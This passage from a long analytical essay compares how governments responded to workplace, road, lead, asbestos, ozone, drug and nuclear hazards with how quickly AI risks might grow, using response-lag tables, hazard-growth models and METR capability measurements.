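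They then studied a federal inspection lottery covering 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, where the effect at first looked weaker. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that workplaces chosen by the lottery had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. About a quarter of the workplaces not chosen were later inspected anyway, which probably hides some of the effect. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent, and that better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many.

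An inspection cost the government about $3,400, so one that prevents even a single serious injury seems well worth the money. These studies measure only the effect of a visit. Workplaces in both groups had to obey the same rules and knew an inspector might come, so regulation as a whole may prevent far more injuries than the experiments can detect.

Yet a rich country can cut back on inspections. Federal inspections in the United States fell 20 percent over six months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to data from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office that the trade journalist Mehta reports.

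### Counting deaths in poorer countries

Estimates from the late 1990s put the fatal accident rate at about 5 per 100,000 workers in established market economies and 14 worldwide. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, has to estimate such figures because many governments don't count most of the deaths. In one ILO study, India had recorded 222 fatal accidents in a year and the Czech Republic 231, although the Czech workforce was about a hundredth the size of India's (UN News, 2005). The ILO thought the true Indian number was 40,000.

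India's workplace death rate was about a hundredth of the Czech rate according to official counts, but about 1.7 times the Czech rate according to the ILO's estimate.

*Global estimates of occupational accidents* (Hämäläinen, Takala and Saarela, 2006) says that developing countries lack proper systems for recording and reporting accidents. The ILO's rates also include only workers covered by the national source, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Fatal occupational injuries among employees*, so a system limited to registered firms misses street traders and casual labourers. The World Bank's *Indicator* notes therefore advise looking at trends more than levels. But trends can also mislead, because a country that starts counting properly as it gets richer will seem to become more dangerous before it becomes safer. The result would be a Kuznets curve whose rise came from better recording.

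Accidents are also only a small part of the harm. The ILO estimates that work killed 2.93 million people in 2019. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Quiet hazards at work are becoming harder to ignore* attributes about 330,000 of those deaths to injuries and 2.6 million to diseases. Many of the diseases, such as those caused by asbestos, take years to appear, so workers are less likely to notice the danger than they would an unguarded blade. In Britain, where fatal injuries have fallen a long way, HSE calls the picture for work-related ill health "more mixed".

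#### Moving the danger abroad

A rich country can lower its own death rate by having people elsewhere do the dangerous work. During the 1980s, owners re-registered most British cargo ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia, leaving mostly safer ships, such as ferries and tugs, on the British register. Roberts and colleagues give this as one reason why deaths in British merchant shipping fell, though re-registering the cargo ships did not in itself make their crews safer.

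The best-known case in manufacturing is Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, which collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Most of the dead were garment workers, many of whom made clothes for Western brands. Large cracks had appeared in the building the day before. A bank there kept its staff away, but garment factory managers ordered theirs back to work. The garment workers could see the cracks too, but they were poor, few belonged to a union, and many feared losing their wages.

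Within weeks, international unions and dozens of clothing brands signed the legally binding Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It paid for independent inspections, published the results and eventually covered more than 1,600 factories. So demand for safety in rich countries helped workers in a poor one, but only after a disaster and only in factories that supplied the brands.

Relocation can't explain most of the improvement in rich countries. American coal miners, both underground and in strip mines, are far safer than their predecessors, and construction work can't be moved abroad.

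### Road deaths

Road deaths follow a pattern closer to the curve for pollution. Kopits and Cropper (2005), in *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth*, studied 88 countries between 1963 and 1999. Deaths per person rose with income, peaked at an income of about $8,600 per person in 1985 international dollars, and then fell. That income is within the range where other researchers had found that air and water pollution peak.

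The curve comes from two opposing trends:

deaths per person = vehicles per person × deaths per vehicle

As a poor country gets richer, vehicles per person at first rise faster than deaths per vehicle fall. If vehicles per person triple while deaths per vehicle halve, deaths per person rise by 50 percent. Later, when most households that want a car have one, vehicle ownership grows more slowly and deaths per person fall. Kopits and Cropper projected that between 2000 and 2020 road deaths would fall by 28 percent in high-income countries and rise by 147 percent in India.

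Their follow-up, *Why Have Traffic Fatalities Declined in Industrialised Countries?* (2008), traced the downward half of the curve mainly to fewer pedestrian deaths. Deaths among people inside vehicles fell partly because of less drunk driving, better medical care and a smaller share of young drivers. Some of these changes came from public policy, and others from rising wealth or an ageing population. Very little of this looks like buyers choosing safer cars, although richer buyers did get cars with better brakes and airbags.

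The United States has since fallen behind other rich countries on road safety. Yellman and Sauber-Schatz (2022), researchers at the CDC, compared it with 28 of them and found that it had the highest road death rate in 2019, at 11.1 per 100,000 people, against an average of 4.8 in the others. Between 2015 and 2019 the American rate barely changed, while the average elsewhere fell by about a tenth. American road deaths then jumped during the pandemic to about 43,000 in 2021, before falling to around 39,000 by 2024.

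The United States is richer than nearly all of those countries. Americans drive more, which accounts for some of the gap, but laws on speed, alcohol and seat belts are also weaker in many states than in Europe. Wealth can also increase the danger to other people. A large pickup truck protects the family inside it, but its weight and high bonnet make a crash worse for anyone on foot. American pedestrian deaths rose by about 80 percent between 2009 and 2022. Bigger vehicles are probably one cause, along with faster roads and distracted drivers.

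### Who can bargain over AI?

Workers and drivers can protect themselves in some ways that people breathing polluted air can't. A worker can often see the danger, ask for more money, join a union or leave, and a driver can slow down. These options improve as people get richer, because someone with savings can afford to refuse a dangerous job. Pedestrians have fewer options, and members of the public endangered by other people's work have no wage to bargain over. In Britain, work-related incidents killed 104 members of the public in 2025/26, compared with 126 workers.

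Some people who face risks from AI are in the same position as the worker or the driver. Warehouse staff whose employer brings in AI-controlled machines can complain about near misses, and their union can demand an emergency stop button. Someone buying a car with automated steering can compare crash records. In these cases, rising incomes should lead to some extra safety even if legislators do nothing.

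Many other people will be in a position more like the pedestrian's. A patient may not know that software chose the dose. A family's local hospital may have to close after a criminal uses AI to break into its computers, though the family was never a customer of the company that built the system. None of these people can demand higher pay for the risk or take their business elsewhere, however rich they become.

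Liability could partly replace the missing bargain. When the law made accidents expensive, American employers started looking for ways to prevent them, and courts could give AI developers the same motive where a victim can show who caused the harm. A company that runs its AI system on its own computers can correct a fault for every user at once, much as a factory owner could fit a guard to a machine. The coal mines suggest that liability would work badly once a company has published a model for anyone to download, because the company, like a mine owner, can't easily watch what people do out of sight.

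Even perfect courts would give too little protection against the worst risks. A company can't lose more than everything it owns, so damage beyond that point costs it nothing extra. Nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so protection against such a risk has to come from rules or safeguards already in place.

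## How long rules take to follow a known harm

Governments must act on warnings to have safeguards in place before a disaster, but they have often waited decades to do so. In 1922 a chemist told the US Public Health Service that adding lead to petrol would be a "serious menace to the public health". The federal government didn't order refiners to start removing lead until 1973.

The response lag is the time between credible evidence of a harm and a binding rule that reduces it. It ranges from one year to several decades in five well-known cases.

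| Case | First credible warning | First binding rule | Peak of use or harm | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1972 in West Germany, 1973 in the United States | Use: mid-1970s | About 50 years |
| Asbestos in Britain | 1898 | 1931, barely enforced; new rules in 1969 | European imports: mid-1970s. British deaths: 2010s | 33 years, or 71 to the new rules |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | 1978 in the United States; 1989 internationally | Production: late 1980s | 4 years, or 15 internationally |
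| Thalidomide and drug safety | 1961 | 1962 in the United States, 1968 in Britain, 1976 in West Germany | Affected births: about 1961 | 1 to 15 years |
| Greenhouse gases | 1965 | 1990 in Finland; 2005 internationally | Not yet reached | 25 years, or 40 internationally |

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for nausea in pregnancy, to severe limb defects in babies. The maker withdrew it in West Germany within about two weeks, so the lag in the table is the time each country took to pass a law to prevent similar harm from other drugs. The 1965 warning about greenhouse gases came from President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers.

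The dates for lead come from Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, and most of those for asbestos come from Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*. Both are chapters in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency series about warnings that governments heeded too late, so the lags are probably longer than average. The table also leaves out warnings that turned out to be false. Needleman had a stake in the lead story, because the lead industry had attacked his research.

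The length of a lag also depends on which warning it is measured from. In *Too little too late*, the historian Bartrip argues that historians who call Britain's 1931 asbestos rules late have relied on hindsight. The 1898 warning was a factory inspector's report of injured lungs. The first health study of asbestos workers, which found lung disease in about a quarter of 363 people, appeared only in 1930. Measured from that study, Britain acted within a year. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought just two prosecutions under them by 1968.

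### Where the years went

Before a warning leads to a law, people have to accept it as evidence, pay attention to it and organise support. Then officials have to enforce the law, and people have to replace the dangerous equipment they already own.

Leaded petrol spent most of its 50 years at the evidence stage, because the companies that sold the lead additive also paid for the research on it. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive. For 40 years, according to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded every study of its effects. Their leading expert, the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, found lead in factory workers who didn't handle the additive and in farmers outside Mexico City. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless, but these comparison groups had also absorbed lead from human activity. The geochemist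 Clair Patterson showed this in the 1960s, when he and his colleagues estimated that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

Evidence about a slow disease takes a long time to build up, even if nobody obstructs it. Lung cancer appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathed asbestos, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appeared after about 40. By then the factories had usually improved their dust controls. Owners could say that the old conditions had made the workers sick, and it would take another 20 years to find out whether the new ones were safe. The Independent reports that 25 years passed between the first cases of mesothelioma and general acceptance that asbestos caused it.

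Evidence of harm may not attract public attention if the harm is spread thinly. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public recognised the danger. The industry made the danger less obvious by selling the additive as "Ethyl" and keeping the word "lead" out of its advertising. Needleman later linked lead in children's teeth to an average loss of about five IQ points, which no parent could have seen in a particular child.

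Organised pressure can move a government quickly. In 1981 the British government refused to require lead-free petrol. A campaign called CLEAR, backed by a millionaire, publicised the science and lobbied politicians. In April 1983 a royal commission recommended that all new cars should run on lead-free petrol. The government, with an election approaching, accepted within half an hour.

Yet Britain and West Germany first decided to limit lead in 1971, following scientific advice and with little public pressure. Officials can act before voters ask them to. Britain moved more slowly than West Germany, possibly because it had Europe's largest factory for lead additives.

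Passing a law took several more years. Ethyl and DuPont sued over the American rule of 1973, and a court struck it down before an appeal restored it in 1976. In the European Community, where every government had to agree, the first common limit came in 1978. Some limits were also very lax. Britain's asbestos limits of 1969 did not account for cancer and were based on a single study by an asbestos company. One of the company's researchers later called the study inadequate. In 1982 Britain told officials to act when a person's blood contained more than 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre. It chose that level after a survey found that the vast majority of people were already below it.

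Enforcement varies with who has to comply. Dasgupta and colleagues cite a 1995 audit in Indonesia that found almost 70 percent of domestic factories were breaking the water pollution rules, compared with about 20 percent of factories owned by multinationals.

Old equipment adds the final delay. American refiners halved their use of lead between 1976 and 1980, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent, but the country didn't finish the phase-out until 1995. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Asbestos lasts even longer in buildings. A London surgeon died of mesothelioma at 47 because, as a student between 1966 and 1973, he had walked through hospital tunnels with damaged asbestos pipe insulation.

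### Why ozone was quick and lead was slow

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors chemist who put lead in petrol, also invented CFCs. Governments dealt with his second invention much faster.

A few chemical companies made the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Negotiators therefore had few opponents to win over, and a company that expected to sell the replacements could gain from a ban. In 1986 DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

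The first bans cost even less, because manufacturers could replace CFCs in most spray cans with other gases or a simple pump, and many Americans had stopped buying the sprays before the 1978 ban. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foams. World CFC production fell for a few years after the spray-can scare, then rose again as these uses grew.

The danger was also easy to picture. People already feared skin cancer, and in May 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, in September 1987. Scientists were still arguing about what caused the "hole", so its discovery probably added more urgency than scientific certainty.

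The United States also had a selfish reason to act, because its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring Americans benefits worth more than a hundred times their cost. No country can expect a return close to that from cutting its own carbon dioxide emissions.

Leaded petrol had a substitute too. Engineers knew in the 1920s that adding alcohol to petrol stopped engines from knocking, and about two dozen other industrial countries were using such additives. Midgley praised alcohol in 1921, but by 1925 he and his employer had invested in lead and said that no alternative was known. So a substitute speeds up regulation only if officials know about it and powerful companies don't lose too much by adopting it.

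General Motors eventually became one of those companies. It sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that new cars would have catalytic converters to meet clean-air rules. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the car industry now needed lead-free petrol. West Germany later backed lead-free petrol for all of Europe because it wanted cars to have converters to protect its forests. American officials had to press for a separate health rule, in case someone invented a converter that could tolerate lead.

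The burden of proof mattered in both the lead and thalidomide cases. At a government conference in 1925, several doctors argued that companies should have to show leaded petrol was safe before selling it. The president of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and insisted that critics prove the danger. But a 1938 American law required drug companies to show that a new medicine was safe. This let Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, keep thalidomide off the American market while she asked for more data.

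The few companies that build the most advanced AI hold much of the evidence about its dangers, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

### How much income explains

Income poorly explains when countries regulated lead. Americans were already among the richest people in the world when leaded petrol went on sale there, and their average income rose more than two and a half times before the government acted. Bans on lead paint became widespread in Europe and Australia between 1909 and the 1930s, but the United States did not ban it for interior surfaces until 1971.

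Income plays a larger role in comparisons across countries. Dasgupta and colleagues report a very close relationship between income and the strictness of air pollution rules in 31 countries. They give three reasons. Societies give pollution control more priority once they have made basic investments in health and education. Richer governments can afford inspectors and technical staff. And richer, better-educated communities can enforce higher standards for themselves.

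But they also describe poor communities that forced factories to change without much help from the state. A paper mill in India installed pollution controls after its neighbours complained, and built a Hindu temple to compensate for the remaining damage. Residents of Rio de Janeiro got a tannery to move to the edge of the city, although that only moved the pollution. In Indonesia and the Philippines, officials published information about large water polluters, whose emissions then fell by 40 to 50 percent in two years. People there could use information about a nearby factory without first becoming rich.

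*Trade, Technology, and the Environment* (Lovely and Popp, 2008) tests what determines when a country first regulates its coal-fired power stations. Six countries limited sulphur dioxide before 1980, and all but the Philippines had incomes of roughly $15,000 to $20,000 per person, in 1995 dollars. Later adopters generally acted at much lower incomes.

Among countries deciding at the same time, richer ones were still more likely to adopt a rule. Lovely and Popp used data from 1980 to 2000 to estimate the chance that a country without a sulphur dioxide rule would adopt one in a given year. Raising income by 10 percent of the average increased that chance by about 36 percent, for example from 10 percent to nearly 14 percent.

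Later adopters could buy the equipment the pioneers had developed to remove sulphur from smoke. Lovely and Popp measured progress in this equipment by counting patents, and found that it sped up regulation more in countries open to trade. Openness could also slow regulation, because firms facing foreign competition can't easily pass the cost of cleaner air on to customers and may fight the rule harder. By the early 1990s, the benefit of easier access to technology outweighed this effect.

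Saikawa and Urpelainen argue in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer* that some developing countries adopt car emission standards to attract foreign technology, which would give poorer countries another reason to regulate early. Neither shortcut helps the first country that faces a new danger, because it has nobody to copy.

Lobbies also had an effect. In some of Lovely and Popp's estimates, a country that produced 10 percent more coal per person than average was about 15 percent less likely to adopt the sulphur rule in a given year. No country in their data adopted one in a year when it elected a president or other chief executive. Britain, by contrast, hurried to act on lead before its 1983 election. This may be because campaigners had already made the issue popular there, while passing a rule with little public support mainly risks angering donors.

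#### Who has the power to object?

Torras and Boyce offer a simple account of why a rich country might still leave a harm alone. They suppose that a government adds up everyone's gains and losses from a polluting activity, but gives more weight to powerful people:

decision = sum of (each person's power × that person's net benefit)

Suppose a polluting factory brings its owners and customers benefits worth 60 and does its neighbours harm worth 100. If everyone has equal power, the total is 60 − 100 = −40, and the government stops the pollution. If the owners and customers have twice as much power as the neighbours, the total is 2 × 60 − 100 = 20, and the pollution continues. Doubling everyone's benefits and harms would not change the decision.

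To test the idea, Torras and Boyce compared seven measures of air and water quality across countries, using literacy, political rights and income inequality as signs of how evenly power was spread. In poorer countries, stronger political rights were associated with better results on all five pollution measures, and higher literacy was associated with better results on three of them and on sanitation. Once they included these factors, income no longer had a statistically significant relationship with smoke or heavy particles, though it still did with several other measures.

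Income inequality had no consistent effect on pollution. In poorer countries, higher inequality was associated with more sulphur dioxide and smoke but fewer heavy particles. Torras and Boyce distrusted their inequality data. Clement and Meunie (2019) surveyed the theory and concluded that reducing inequality could either raise or lower pollution.

The findings on rights are stronger, but they rely on one score per country, so they can't show what happens when a country becomes freer. Lovely and Popp found no clear effect of political rights on when countries adopted sulphur rules. Rights may affect enforcement, or what people can do without a law, more than they affect when a law first passes.

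### After a disaster

The thalidomide disaster quickly led to a law in the United States because Congress already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his proposals were in trouble. In July 1962 a newspaper reported how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the market, and by October the president had signed a law requiring stronger evidence for new drugs. Few American babies had been harmed. West Germany had thousands of victims but didn't create a full system of drug approval until 1976.

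Leaded petrol shows what can happen when the shock comes before the evidence. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died after hallucinations and convulsions. Newspapers covered the deaths heavily, New York banned leaded petrol, and Ethyl suspended sales the following May. A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 people and found "no good grounds" for a ban. It warned that wider use might be more dangerous and urged further research, which the Public Health Service never carried out. Lead then almost disappeared as a public health issue for 35 years.

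Television later had more success with asbestos. In 1982 a two-hour British documentary followed Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma after working for a few months at an asbestos factory. The public became angry, and here too officials already had proposals to act on. In response, the government carried out the recommendations of an inquiry that had reported three years earlier, and it tightened the exposure limits in 1984.

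People's own spending is the easiest measure of how long they stay alarmed. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher studied flood insurance in American communities. The number of policies rose by about 9 percent in the year after a flood, then gradually returned to its old level over roughly nine years, although the risk of another flood had not changed.

Politicians may also respond to alarm with looser rules. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found that American state legislators introduced 15 percent more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting. The number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 75 percent in states with Republican-controlled legislatures. The study found no significant change in the laws passed when Democrats were in control. People want action after a disaster, but they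 may disagree about what would make them safer.

### Nuclear power: too much safety?

Rich societies sometimes regulate a danger heavily while tolerating a larger one. *Perception of Risk* (Paul Slovic, 1987) describes a study in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Experts ranked it twentieth. According to estimates compiled by Our World in Data, accidents and air pollution cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal and 0.03 from nuclear power, including deaths from the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

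Germany offers the clearest case that fear of nuclear power has killed people. In 2010 its government extended the working lives of its reactors, but less than four months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, parliament voted to close them all by 2022. The economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019) that coal replaced much of the lost electricity and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

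Nuclear power may instead have such a good record because governments regulated it strictly. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, its containment building kept in most of the radioactive material. The Chernobyl reactor had no such building, and the Soviet public had no way to demand one. A low death rate under strict rules doesn't show that the rules were unnecessary, especially when the worst accidents are rare.

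Fear of accidents can't explain all of the nuclear industry's decline. New orders in the United States had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates and construction delays made reactors expensive. Safety rules also raised costs, but it is hard to say how much of that increase was excessive.

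The argument for strict rules is stronger for the design of new reactors than for Germany's decision to close existing ones while it was still burning coal. Income doesn't explain that decision, since France is nearly as rich and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

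## When the hazard grows faster than the response

A slow government does more harm when the danger is growing fast. Suppose a hazard grows at a rate h and the response lag is L years. By the time the rule takes effect, the hazard has multiplied by:

e^(h × L)

where e is about 2.718. If the hazard grows by 4 percent a year and the rule takes 20 years, the hazard is about 2.2 times as large when the rule takes effect. If it doubles every six months and the rule takes only three years, a year less than the United States needed to restrict CFCs, the hazard is 64 times as large.

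Suppose both hazards start at 0.1 percent a year:

| | Grows 4% a year, 20-year lag | Doubles every six months, three-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard when the rule takes effect | 0.22% a year | 6.4% a year |
| Cut that would restore the starting level | 55% | 98% |
| Chance of catastrophe during the lag | 3% | 4.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe in one further year of delay | 0.2% | 13% |
| Time for growth to undo a single 90% cut | 58 years | 20 months |

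The chance of catastrophe during the lag is similar in both cases, because the lag exposes people to the fast-growing hazard for only three years. But another year of delay past the deadline is nearly 60 times as dangerous when the hazard is growing fast. A single strict rule would also soon be too weak, so legislators would have to keep tightening it.

### How fast is the hazard growing?

Nobody has measured h for AI. Researchers measure what AI systems can do, and a system can become much more capable without a matching increase in danger.

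The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each of its tasks takes a human expert. An AI model's time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revision in January 2026 put the doubling time closer to four months for models released since 2023. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 35-fold at the first rate and several hundred-fold at the second. The newest models' horizons are less certain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving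 rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

Doublings of the horizon also don't all represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

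AI's performance in real work also seems to lag behind its benchmark results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's actual figure and 41 times Google's. This gap offers little reassurance, because 33-fold is only about five doublings, or two and a half years if each takes six months. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

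We could measure capability perfectly and still not know the hazard. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, the exponent α determines how fast the hazard grows with capability. If capability multiplies by 64 and policy stays the same, the hazard multiplies by 64 when α is 1, but only by 8 when α is 0.5. Some hazards may also jump. A system that can help with nine of the ten steps in making a dangerous virus may add little danger until it can help with the tenth.

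In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic, which makes Claude, that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A low hazard is less reassuring if it is growing fast. For example, a hazard of 0.001 percent a year that doubled every six months would pass 1 percent a year within five years.

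*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) uses forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity. Half were experts on such risks, and half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term predictions. The experts' median estimates were 1.22 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 10.25 percent by 2100.

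Spreading those chances evenly over the years between the dates gives about 0.15 percent a year until 2030, 0.34 percent a year from then until 2050, and 0.05 percent a year after that. The experts expected the hazard to rise, though much more slowly than doubling every six months, and then fall. The superforecasters' answers imply much lower rates, which roughly double after 2030 and barely fall after 2050. Both groups gave their forecasts in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI.

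### Safety on a fixed timetable

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model has a planner who responds to danger as it appears. To show what happens when the response doesn't depend on technology, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable. With a starting hazard of 0.1 per unit of time, it becomes:

hazard rate = 0.1 × A × s

A is the level of technology and s is the share of its danger that remains after safety measures. The two change over time, t, as follows:

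s = (1 + t)^−2

A = (1 + t)^k

Safety improves by the same amount each year regardless of technology, and k sets how fast technology advances. The original example omits the 0.1, which lowers the chance of survival but doesn't change the value of k at which survival becomes impossible.

Survival depends on the total hazard over all time. When k is below 1, that total is 0.1 ÷ (1 − k), and the chance of survival is e raised to minus that number. With k = 0.5, the total is 0.2 and the chance of survival is about 82 percent. If k is 1 or more, the total is infinite. Counting time in decades gives:

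| k | Hazard per decade after 90 years | Chance of surviving forever | Time until the chance of catastrophe reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 82% | Never |
| 0.9 | 0.8% | 37% | Over a million years |
| 1 | 1% | 0 | About 10,000 years |
| 1.5 | 3.2% | 0 | About 190 years |
| 2 | 10% | 0 | About 70 years |

When k is 1.5, the hazard falls every year, and officials could truthfully report steady progress, but it falls so slowly that catastrophe is still certain. When k is 1, catastrophe is also certain eventually, but there is an even chance of lasting 10,000 years rather than 70.

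This is the formal version of the worry that AI will outrun public demand for safety. Faster technological progress increases the danger at each date but leaves s unchanged. Much of government does move at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. Parliaments meet in sessions, treaty negotiators gather every year or two, and a new inspector takes time to train.

The example is also severe, because steady percentage growth eventually overtakes any fixed power of time. On this timetable, even technology that advances by 1 percent a year is eventually fatal. If safety and the danger from technology both grow at steady percentage rates instead, the hazard falls as long as safety grows faster.

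The real world lies somewhere between a fixed timetable and a planner who sees everything. If each 1 percent advance in technology also cuts the remaining danger by about 0.5 percent, beyond what the timetable already does, the limit on k doubles from 1 to 2. If each 1 percent advance cuts it by 1 percent, no speed of progress is fatal. So optimists and skeptics disagree partly about how much safety improves when technology speeds up, which nobody has measured.

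### Growth against clean-up

Pollution also depends on whether growth outpaces clean-up. Stern finds that in fast-growing middle-income countries, growth raises emissions by more than clean-up efforts cut them. In rich countries, growth is slower and those efforts can outweigh its effect.

Stern estimated that each extra 1 percent of income adds 0.89 percent to carbon dioxide emissions. If other changes cut emissions by 3 percent a year, a country's income can grow by up to about 3.4 percent a year without its emissions rising. If income grows by 8 percent a year and the other changes stay the same, emissions rise by about 4 percent a year and double in 17 years.

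The downward half of the Kuznets curve may partly reflect slow economic growth in rich countries, whether or not their citizens demand less pollution. Stern describes a model by the economists William Brock and Scott Taylor in which society always spends the same share of its output on reducing pollution. Emissions can still rise at first in poorer countries because their economies are growing quickly. Stern is not fully convinced, because poorer countries have not tended to grow much faster than rich ones.

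An AI boom would make people richer and give them more reason to want safety. But if slow growth helped rich countries clean up pollution, the boom would remove that advantage by bringing back the growth rates at which clean-up has tended to fall behind.

Clean-up can outpace even fast economic growth, as it did in China. After severe smog in Beijing in January 2013, the central government ordered the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou to cut fine particles by 15 to 25 percent by 2017. Over those four years, the average concentration that people in China breathed fell by about a third, while the economy grew by about 7 percent a year. Particle pollution per unit of output therefore fell by nearly half, or about 15 percent a year.

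This is partly consistent with Stern's findings, because he too found that particulate concentrations fall above a certain income. He found that growth raises sulphur dioxide emissions at every income, yet China's fell by more than half in the same four years, so fast growth doesn't make clean-up impossible. But China already had the equipment to remove sulphur from smoke, and officials knew which power stations and boilers to fix. Its carbon dioxide emissions, which are much harder to remove, were higher at the end of the decade than in 2013.

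To stop a hazard that doubles every six months from rising, safety measures would have to remove three-quarters of it every year. China cut particle pollution by about 15 percent a year in one of the fastest clean-ups any large country has achieved.

### When the first harm is final

Beijing's air could recover because fine particles settle or wash out within days or weeks once factories stop releasing them, but that did nothing for the people the smog had already killed. A hazard's eventual decline is much less reassuring when the harm it does while growing is permanent.

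Growth may also stop before the curve turns downward. Arrow and colleagues objected to growing first and cleaning up later partly because the damage could be severe enough to halt growth.

Suppose a country needs 20 years of growth to reach its turning point, and each year carries a 3 percent chance of damage that ends growth for good. The country has only a 54 percent chance of reaching it. A serious AI disaster could do this kind of damage even if nearly everyone survived. For example, an attack that wrecked power grids and banks would destroy some of the wealth that was supposed to pay for safety.

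Irreversible harm can also be a reason to adopt a promising technology slowly, contrary to the usual advice. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) modelled a technology that raises productivity but might cause a disaster. Society learns more about the risk over time, and if the disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back.

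In their model, the best course is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up as confidence in it grows. If the possible damage rises in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. Companies adopt it too quickly when they don't bear all of the damage.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner already knows the hazard rate, so it has no such reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for patience depends on what people learn in the meantime. If a hospital tries an AI system in one ward, doctors can find its mistakes before the other wards depend on it. But if a danger comes only from much more capable systems, people learn less about it from a few years without an accident.

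Clancy's calculations show how much the case for caution can depend on whether the harm could end civilisation. He asks whether faster science is worthwhile if it also helps people engineer deadly viruses. The gains in health and income outweigh the new dangers if those dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to the annual death rate and can't end civilisation. The tournament's forecasts are well below that level, even though they include terrible pandemics.

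The answer is much less clear if civilisation might end. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, using the experts' figure, it is better not to accelerate science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare. The future would have to be worth far more for that to hold with the superforecasters' figure. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

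### Evidence that AI is speeding up

The delay calculation assumed a steady growth rate, but AI progress has been accelerating. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

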